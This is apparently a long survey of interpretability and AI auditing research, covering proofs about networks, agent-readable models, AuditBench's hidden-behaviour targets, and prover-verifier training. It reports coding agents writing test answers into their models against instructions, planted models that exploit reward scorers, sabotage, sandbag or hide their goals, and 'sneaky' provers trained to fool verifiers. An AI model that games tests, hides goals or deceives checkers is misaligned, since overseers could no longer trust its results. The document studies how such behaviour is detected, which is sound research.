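Two research teams had given different explanations of networks trained to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third explanation and used a verifier to compare it with one of the earlier two. The verifier receives the network's parameters and a text that encodes the explanation. Its guarantee must be valid even if the explanation is false, so adding a claim that the network is 99 percent accurate to the explanation can't improve the guarantee. This design rules out the leakage that tests on people and language models have to control for.

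On 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, checking the new explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks and almost no accuracy for about half. The earlier explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks on which their explanation had failed, they found that many worked differently from how it described. They had not noticed this before the proofs failed.

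They regard a tight guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless guarantee as only weak evidence against it. The earlier explanation, for example, was right about individual parts of the network but too incomplete to support a proof. A person also has to translate each explanation into something the verifier can use, and may do so badly.

Later work has extended these proofs, though only to fairly simple cases. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied lacked the layers of simple units that most transformers contain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies such a layer in a network that adds numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours. The researchers found that each unit in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the layer adds up these areas. This let them put an upper limit on the layer's error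 without trying every pair of numbers.

Researchers still had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to derive a proof for any network that has a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single set of features. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful limits for single layers, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole network.

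One way around the accumulating errors is to accept a good estimate instead of a guarantee. *Competing with sampling* sets out this approach as a research programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded Gross and colleagues. An algorithm would read a formal explanation of a network, possibly as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and estimate how often the network behaves in a certain way, such as producing a catastrophic output. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time.

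For example, suppose an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. All three hold once in 10¹⁸ cases, so finding this out by trial would take about 10¹⁸ runs. An algorithm that used their independence could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which would take about three million runs. To rule out explanations that simply contain the final estimate, ARC requires the algorithm to answer questions about randomly chosen situations.

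Even tiny networks are still difficult to understand. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, the largest model its researchers had more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they could not explain the 95.3 percent accuracy of a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

A proof may also describe a different computation from the one that runs. *TorchLean* (2026) gives the example of a certificate based on the wrong convention for padding inputs. The certificate is valid, but not for the intended computation. *TorchLean* reduces this risk by using one definition of the network both to run it and to prove things about it in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

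### Models written for an AI agent

An AI agent can read an equation much as a person does, but most tools for fitting readable models were designed for people, and their output may be a chart or a very long table. *Agentic-imodels*, a May 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the National University of Singapore, describes a test of how well a language model understands a fitted model from its printed text alone. The researchers then had coding agents search for models that do well on the test and also predict accurately.

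For each question, the researchers generate artificial data from a known formula, fit the model to it and give a language model, GPT-4o, the model's printed text. In one example, the data come from 3 × *x*0 + 2 × *x*1 plus random noise, with a third input, *x*2, that has no effect. The fitted model prints:

y = 2.98 × *x*0 + 1.97 × *x*1 + 0.03 × *x*2 + 0.01

When asked for the model's output with *x*0 set to 2 and the other inputs set to 0, the reader should calculate 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. The formula that generated the data would give 6. A program marks the answer right if it falls within a set margin.

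The 200 questions cover six areas: predictions for particular inputs (43), which inputs matter (32), the effect of changing an input (32), working backwards from an output to an input (28), the structure of the model (28) and predictions for complicated functions such as curves and thresholds (37). Working backwards is hard: across all the models tested, GPT-4o answered the simplest prediction question correctly 90 percent of the time and the simplest backwards question 25 percent of the time. For example, to find the *x*0 that makes the equation output 8.95, the reader has to calculate (8.95 − 0.01) ÷ 2.98 = 3. GPT-4o failed a question of this type on the same equation, although the text contained everything it needed.

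The researchers gave coding agents a file containing a basic model and told them to improve it repeatedly. After each change, the agent measured and recorded the model's prediction error on 65 datasets and its score on 43 of the questions. Nine runs with Claude Code and Codex produced 467 models. The researchers kept the other 157 questions for a final test.

They compared these models with 16 standard ones, ranking all of them by prediction error on each dataset and averaging the ranks.

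| Model | Prediction rank (0 is best, 1 is worst) | Share of the 157 questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables (standard) | 0.16 | 17% |
| Linear regression (standard) | 0.60–0.82 | 69% |
| Small decision tree, HSTree (standard) | 0.60–0.82 | 66% |
| HingeEBM (new) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (new) | 0.36 | 80% |
| HingeGAM (new) | 0.49 | 78% |

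The standard models either predicted well or were easy to read, and the new ones did both. HingeEBM's advantage over linear regression is mostly in prediction. Its readability score was 71 percent, against 69 percent for linear regression, a difference of only about three correct answers that could easily be chance. TeacherStudentRuleSpline got about 17 more answers right than linear regression. These new models are among ten that the researchers selected from 467, which probably inflates their scores slightly.

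The successful models usually had a strict limit on the length of their printed text, such as a maximum number of terms or a tree depth of two. Standard models whose text grows with the data, such as the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, predicted well but scored badly on the questions. This fits the condition from Barbiero and colleagues that a model must combine its concepts in ways its reader can work through, since a language model answering from a printed page can evidently work through only so much.

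### How much the scores depend on the reader

The researchers tested 41 of the models again with other language models as readers. GPT-5.4's scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83, and Claude Haiku 4.5's did at 0.85, although Haiku saw slightly reworded questions. The models therefore ranked in broadly the same order with each reader, but most scored lower with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4o, and higher with Haiku.

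Some of GPT-5.4's lower scores are more accurate than GPT-4o's, because GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printed text did not contain the answer, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, the scores for TabPFN and the EBM fell to about zero, and the score for a standard model made of many small trees fell from 53 to 15 percent. Part of a low score from GPT-4o may therefore be luck. Asking the same questions with no text, or with another model's text, would measure how much of the score is luck, as Chen's shuffled explanations did for neurons.

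### Whether the models helped agents analyse data

To test whether the new models were useful, the researchers gave ten of them to four AI agents working on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets. Each dataset comes with a research question and an analysis by experts. GPT-4o scored the agents' analyses from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity by comparing them with the experts' analyses.

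| Agent | Score with standard tools | Score with the new models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

The agents that had scored lowest with standard tools gained the most, while Codex had little room to improve. On a mortgage-lending dataset, the printed multipliers drew attention to a small effect of the applicant's gender, and the average score of Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6.

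The researchers also pointed the agents to two existing packages for interpretable models, to test whether recommending any package would help. This changed the Copilot agents' scores by between −2.4 and +3.4 percent and raised Codex's by just under 3 percent, so the recommendation alone explains little of the larger gains agents made with the new models. But those agents also received a guide to using the models, and clear instructions may have contributed.

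A more serious weakness is that a language model, GPT-4o, was the judge. Comparing each answer with an expert analysis made judging easier, but GPT-4o may still have rewarded confident wording or a familiar layout. Most of the new models had also been optimised for GPT-4o as the reader. The paper lists the judge as a limitation. Having experts mark a sample of the analyses would show whether data scientists also see an improvement when GPT-4o's score rises by three points.

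### Models that recited the answers

Some coding agents wrote test answers into their models, although the researchers had told them not to. Several models, especially those from Codex at its highest effort setting, did much better on the 43 questions used in the search than on the 157 held back. When the researchers read the printed text of these models, they often found answers to the test questions.

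This is leakage again, but here the optimisation itself produced it, because the agents' task was to raise a score and printing the answers raised it. After the researchers excluded the suspicious models, scores on the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.65 across the remaining 228. That suggests most of the improvement was real, although dropping the models with the largest gaps was bound to raise the correlation.

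Holding questions back catches a model that recites particular answers. It would be less likely to catch a model that prints notes tailored to the types of question, because the held-back questions cover the same six areas. The researchers suggest hiding all the questions from the agents. Wu and colleagues' verifier doesn't need this protection because it checks every claim against the network's parameters. However, it works only on networks small enough to prove claims about.

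### Models that print one equation and use another

In eight of the ten selected models, the printed text is separate from the model that makes the predictions. HingeEBM, for example, first fits a model made of straight segments. If enough of the remaining errors can be explained, it then fits an EBM to them and adds the two results. It prints only a simplified version of the first model.

In an example that the researchers give, the data follow 2 × *x*0 + 0.5 × *x*1 plus an effect of *x*2 that rises by 1.5 per unit above zero but only 0.3 per unit below it. HingeEBM prints:

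y = 1.9688 × *x*0 + 0.5194 × *x*1 + 1.5351 × *x*2 − 0.1190

When *x*2 is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the equation gives 2.95, close to the true value of 3. When *x*2 is −2, it gives −3.19, but the true value is −0.6. The hidden part of the model captures the change in slope, so the model's real prediction should be much closer to −0.6. An agent that trusts the equation will therefore badly mispredict the model's output for negative values of *x*2. The text is also headed "Ridge Regression", the name of a different method.

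The table's scores for HingeEBM therefore measure different things. Its prediction rank of 0.19 includes the hidden part, while GPT-4o answered the questions from only the printed part. The questions use artificial data, often from simple formulas on which the two parts nearly agree, so the mismatch barely lowers the model's score. A better test would rank the printed equation's own predictions on the 65 datasets. If the equation ranked about as poorly as linear regression, an agent reading it would have understood a model no more accurate than linear regression.

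A model's text can be simplified without misleading the reader. SmartAdditive, another of the ten, replaces an input's curve with a single multiplier only if a straight line accounts for more than 90 percent of the curve's variation. Otherwise, it prints the curve as a table. On the same data, it gave *x*0 and *x*1 a multiplier each and printed a table for *x*2 that showed the change in slope at zero. It predicts much less accurately than HingeEBM, with a rank of 0.62, but its text matches its behavior more closely.

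The researchers did not test whether people can read any of the new models. A short equation looks easy to read, but HingeEBM's would mislead the clerk in the same way it would mislead an agent. The apartment experiments also showed that people can miss a model's mistakes even when they see the equation it actually uses.

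## Why do tools that reveal a model's behaviour not always help an AI agent?

Testers could grade the agents that read printed models because the testers had generated the data themselves. Someone auditing a large language model for unwanted behaviour has no known answers to check against, so researchers train a model to behave in a known, unusual way, give it to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the investigator finds it.

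Suppose the estate agency secretly changes its pricing program to take 10,000 euros off every flat with exactly two bathrooms, then asks an agent what is wrong with the program. The agent finds the fault in 6 of 16 attempts when it sees only prices, and in 10 of 16 when a tool also shows it the program's intermediate sums. The tool's gain, calculated like the explanation gain, is 62.5 − 37.5 = 25 percentage points. In this test, though, the agent also has to decide what to ask, when to use the tool and what its output means.

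### The human teams

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a test with people. They trained a language model with a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated scorer used in its training, even when the scorer was wrong. Four teams who did not know the goal investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features they inspected helped them identify the goal.

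Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19 to 99 percent. Repeating the test with the same people can't narrow that range, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors differ in skill and that recruiting enough experts is nearly impossible. The company therefore gave the same model to an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent found the model's goal 13 percent of the time and often fixated on its early ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent.

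In these runs, tools for reading the model's internals and a search engine for its training data were key to finding the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a later audit in which people who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed and tested its agent on the same model, which may have inflated the results. The runs also involved only one hidden goal, so they provide little evidence about which tools work in general.

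### 56 models with something to hide

AuditBench covers 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Each behaviour has four versions, for a total of 56 target models, all built on Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it and two from example conversations. In each pair, one version resists questioning more strongly than the other, but none readily admits to its behaviour. The researchers checked that every target showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did.

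The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is well behind the best current ones. It can always chat with the target. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has one extra tool:

- Three tools let the agent prompt the target in unusual ways, for example by having it continue a piece of raw text instead of answering a question.
- Three more do the same, but another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs the target on all of them and returns the results.
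- One gives the agent summaries of 50 conversations that a separate auditing program, Petri, has already held with the target.
- Five read or alter the target's internal activity. They include sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates activity partway through the network into words), activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity) and steering, which pushes the activity in a chosen direction, such as towards honesty.

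The agent works until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A language model compares the list with the true description and counts the investigation as a success if any guess matches. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of 56 targets and 13 set-ups, 11,648 in total.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (plain chat) | 35.5% |
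| Unusual prompting, agent writes the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Unusual prompting, another model writes many prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The test is lenient because it allows ten guesses and has no penalty for wrong ones. An agent could list common suspicions, such as flattery or political bias, and sometimes be right by luck. Marking each list against a different target's behaviour would show how often this happens, as Chen's shuffled explanations did for neurons. But such luck should affect all the set-ups similarly, so it can't easily explain a gain of 22.5 points.

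Some of that gain probably comes from seeing more of the target's answers. The 25,000 tokens don't include what the tools return, so an agent that gets 100 answers from one call sees far more of the target's behaviour than one that writes each prompt itself. This hardly matters to someone choosing a tool, but it means the result is not purely evidence that varied prompts are better.

### Results by type of target

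The average success rates hide large differences between targets.

| How the target learned its behaviour | Resistance to questioning | Average change with the five internal tools | Best prompt-writing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 0 | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above plain chat |

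Averaged over all 56 models, the five internal tools did about as well as plain chat. Steering towards honesty did 13.2 points worse, so the other four must have done about three points better on average. Activation oracles and one other kind of steering did best, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of target. The smaller differences are uncertain, because each plain-chat figure in the breakdown comes from 14 × 16 = 224 runs, which gives a standard error of up to √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 224), or about 3 points.

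The prompt-writing tool with the 86.6 percent success rate has the target continue raw text, which suits a model that was trained on documents. On the hardest targets, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat. A developer who tested only on the easiest type of target would have concluded that nearly every tool was useful.

Some tools greatly helped the agent identify particular behaviours. One target is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone brings up specific legislation. On the easiest version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and regulation, and 14 with an activation oracle. Another target gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. No internal tool helped with that one, but when a tool had the target write messages as if it were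 the user, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

The target models needed testing too. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan 11,060 transcripts and found that some targets kept writing after their answer and made up the user's reply. This happened in 20.3 percent of the sampled transcripts, almost all from one group of models. Some of the training data had mistakenly taught the models to write the user's part. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3 percent of responses to 0.6 percent, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

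### Three reasons for the gap

Running full investigations is expensive, so the researchers first tested each tool without an agent. They collected its output for a target, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 what the hidden behaviour was, and asked whether the output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this mismatch the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

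Agents often don't use the tool, or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target model continue raw text, it never used that option. When agents wrote their own prompts for this tool, they succeeded only about 15 percent of the time on behaviours that are reliably uncovered by the version that writes the prompts itself. When agents could choose the opening words of the target's answer, they often chose words the target would probably have used anyway, and so learned nothing new.

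A tool can also distract an agent from an approach that was working. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of them used those questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, which agents with plain chat almost never considered. The summaries did help agents identify a target that defers to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 with plain chat. But when the target withheld information to protect animals, agents with summaries succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with plain chat. Steering the target towards honesty was worse, because steered targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued those confessions.

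Finally, an agent may see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target appears to solve impossible coding problems by writing the test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never looked for the built-in answers. Another target grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

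This last problem partly results from how the researchers tested the tools. A judge who knows the answer can recognise a clue that would mean nothing to an investigator facing a long list of features. The engineers in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment had the same difficulty with irrelevant cues they had no reason to suspect. Part of the gap between tool and agent therefore arises because checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of one. The researchers' second test without an agent is fairer in this respect, because a model sees all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses without being told the answer.

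### When the tool's output is uninformative

A tool can also fail to help an agent because its output adds nothing to what the agent already knows. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates this from poor use of the tool. The test uses 720 small language models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule about one to four of ten facts. Some models explain their rule correctly, some give no explanation, and some confidently describe a different rule.

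The agent receives ten of a model's decisions, with or without one tool's output for the same ten cases, and states the rule it infers. Another language model then applies that rule to 90 new cases. The agent can't choose what to ask or when to use the tool. When the models explained themselves correctly, reading the explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they did not, the best tools, which measure how much each fact affects the output, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a method for tracing circuits gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of these three mostly reflected which facts were present and their values, regardless of the role the facts played in the decision.

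They also prove a limit on what any tool can add, even for a perfect agent:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × *I*)

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's answer beyond what the agent already has, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A gain of 5 points requires *I* to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. No tool can help when *I* is 0, and *I* is nearly 0 if the model has already explained its rule truthfully and completely. Before crediting an internal tool with finding a behaviour, a study should therefore check whether the agent could have found it by asking the model.

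### An agent that explains a network's parts

Researchers know the answer to a planted test because they put it there. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its answers from six published analyses in which people had worked out how a language model performs a small task. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The part of the network that performs the task is called a circuit, and consists mostly of attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. The published analyses sort each circuit's components into two to seven groups and describe what each group does.

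For each component, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 looked at initial results, proposed three to five explanations, ran experiments to choose between them, and repeated the process until it judged its explanation adequate. This took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass. Another language model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

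Both systems agreed fairly well with the published analyses, and the agent did no better overall than the single pass. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report that an agent did do better at describing single features. Their agent revised each description up to four times, and one of the revisions ranked first for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending on the language model. But if the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 percent of the time by chance. The agent also guided its revisions with the same measures the researchers used to rank the descriptions, so this is weak evidence that greater autonomy helps.

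Haklay and colleagues' own comparison is also hard to interpret, because matching a published answer can mislead in several ways:

- **The published answer may be wrong or incomplete.** One analysis describes a head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 ordinary passages. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks.
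- **The language model may have memorised the paper.** When the researchers simply asked Claude about the circuit for the "Mary and John" task, it listed the components and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering it. Claude had not mentioned this while working on the task, and it mostly used different terms from the paper's, so a reader of its reports would probably not have noticed.
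- **The answer may be easy to guess.** Claude could guess an algorithm much like the published one for a task that involves tracking which object is in which box, although it did not recognise the study. Where an analysis has only two groups, picking one at random is right half the time.

The agent also gets no credit in this comparison for good experiments. In the "Mary and John" task, the agent tested whether a head still worked with companies instead of people, and with verbs other than "gave". The single pass could not run any tests, but it got the same score if it reached the same description.

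To find out how far Claude relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the experimental results by a chosen amount α:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

A system that only recited the paper would do equally well at any α. Both systems did much worse when α exceeded 0.7, so they were using the evidence. Below that their scores hardly changed, but the experiment can't show whether they used memory to fill in missing evidence or could still see the real pattern through the noise.

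### Swapping components that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely change the model's output. The researchers swap the part of each head that determines where it looks, then separately the part that determines what it copies, and measure how much the probabilities of the next word change:

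distance between two heads = ½ × (change from swapping where they look + change from swapping what they copy)

Each change is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the probabilities stay exactly the same. A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is then:

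score = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

A head with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.67. A head closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. The researchers averaged the scores over all the heads in a circuit, using 40 examples of each task.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (average) | Single-pass groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
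| "Mary and John", Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, which suggests that the test measures something real. In four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher also agreed more with the published ones, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74, but in the Pythia task the correlation was only 0.03. Results varied a lot between runs, so the test could help choose the best of several runs when nobody knows the right answer.

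However, the method tests only the grouping. An agent that correctly groups three heads but describes them wrongly gets a full score, so the descriptions need a separate test. Two heads that have little effect on the output will also seem interchangeable, even if they do different things. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

A planted behaviour is a useful test of tools only if the tools that find it would also find behaviours that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity in a recognisable way, which may make it easier to audit than a model whose fault developed gradually.

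Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way a behaviour is planted affects how easily it can be found. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals still found the behaviour much more easily in some models than in others, and which methods made it easiest to find varied with the behaviour. Mixing the behaviour into the model's original training, which is closer to how an accidental fault might arise, often made it harder to find. In another experiment, a second model learned the behaviour only by imitating the first one's answers. Activation oracles led to the right behaviour 16.3 percent of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1 percent in models trained directly.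 The best results generally required comparing the model with its original version, which an auditor may not have.

More realistic models are not always harder to read, though. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities. When they retrained 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models more gently, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in *Pando*.

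Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in medical models and had an agent audit 163 of them. The agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three internal tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty made the agent worse at finding the age bias. An internal tool detected more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the sex bias in models that had kept more conversational ability. A tool's success with one planted behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its success with another.

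AuditBench also has no harmless models. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, and an agent that always reports something suspicious would be a nuisance. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models and three that sabotaged Anthropic's work but hadn't been trained to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Two harmless models are too few to rule out a high rate of false alarms, because auditors who wrongly flagged 78 percent of harmless models would still clear both 5 percent of the time.

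A harmless model is a fair control only if the agent can't tell from the test setup that it is harmless. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to find flaws planted in models that predict patients' outcomes, using only code that requested predictions. The tool added the flaw in a layer that an error message could have exposed, so the researchers hid that layer from every error message. They also checked that flawed and clean models responded in the same form, logged every call, and read any in which the agent had tried to inspect the tool instead of querying the model.

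Auditing agents sometimes find behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic built an agent to hold hundreds of probing conversations at once, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. While auditing Claude 4, it also found an unplanted one, which Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Nobody has a complete list of Claude 4's unplanned behaviours, so we can't know what share of them the agent found.

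## Can people follow what a model has learned to make clear to another machine?

GPT-4o could answer questions about the new models in *Agentic-imodels*, but nobody checked whether people could read them. Two other projects involved both machines and people. In one, researchers trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check, then had people check the solutions under a time limit. In the other, researchers used a weaker chess program to pick out ideas that a much stronger program had learned, then taught those ideas to grandmasters.

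### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics by reinforcement learning. A program rewarded the model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways at once, and late in training its working was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The reward did not depend on the working, so nothing kept it readable.

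They then tried prover-verifier training. The strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, scores them. The verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its original training. The researchers divided the problems between the two models so that they never trained on the same one, and repeated two steps for several rounds:

1. **Train the verifier.** It sees equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher. The right answers are already known, so nobody has to mark the solutions.
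2. **Train the prover.** Its instructions give it one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions too, so an error it misses in one round is less likely to get past it in the next.

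The exact reward compares each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem:

relative score = verifier's score − average score for that problem

If the relative score is above zero, the prover gains that amount when the solution suits its role and loses it when it does not. The prover loses 1 point for any solution that scores at or below the average. Suppose the average is 0.2. In the helpful role, the prover gains 0.7 for a correct solution that scores 0.9 and loses 0.7 for a wrong one with the same score. It loses 1 for a correct solution that scores 0.1, so it loses more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong but fairly convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because a version that put correctness first trained badly. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell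 them apart without judging the mathematics.

The size of the verifier also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller still, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped improving, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

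### People with 45 seconds per solution

To find out whether people benefited too, the researchers gave 75 people a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, with 45 seconds to judge each one. Nobody learned whether their judgments were right, and nobody worked for more than four hours, which limited practice and fatigue. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, leaving 15,983 judgments.

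The paper charts people's accuracy without printing the percentages, but OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers as on solutions from a less heavily trained one. During prover-verifier training, by contrast, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the solutions about as well as they had judged those of the starting model, which solved fewer problems.

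Clarity to the verifier therefore carried over to people, although the training used no human judgments. This may not always happen. In a variant without the two roles, the prover was rewarded only for high scores from the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This was a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have hidden a difference.

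The same pilot suggests that the training also produces errors that people miss. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, an error visible in that line alone. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three. The rest of its arithmetic was correct and gave 75 for the father's age, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, although tiredness could also have caused this. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such solutions to train models that criticise other models' work.

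The main experiment shows that people could tell right answers from wrong ones, but not that they understood the model. As Kirchner and colleagues note, a solution can be easy to check without describing how the model reached its answer. They also used a single set of fairly easy problems, and dropped about a third of them because the model's attempts at each were either all right or all wrong.

### The cost of clarity

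The clearer model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, prover-verifier training improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60 and 80 percent, which would mean the starting model solved about 40 percent.

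One possible reason is that the same text had to both work out the answer and persuade the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could rewrite the first one's working, and Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then leave it unchanged. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier. In its ordinary role, the translator earns rewards for a convincing version that keeps the solver's answer, but loses points for being convincing when that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and earns rewards for arguing convincingly for a different one.

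Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI did. Their solver and translator had 7 billion parameters, and their verifier had 1.5 billion. They tested the models on 1,024 new problems.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8 percent of the time, so the rewriting barely reduced accuracy. However, the comparison with ordinary training may overstate the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may explain some of its loss of accuracy.

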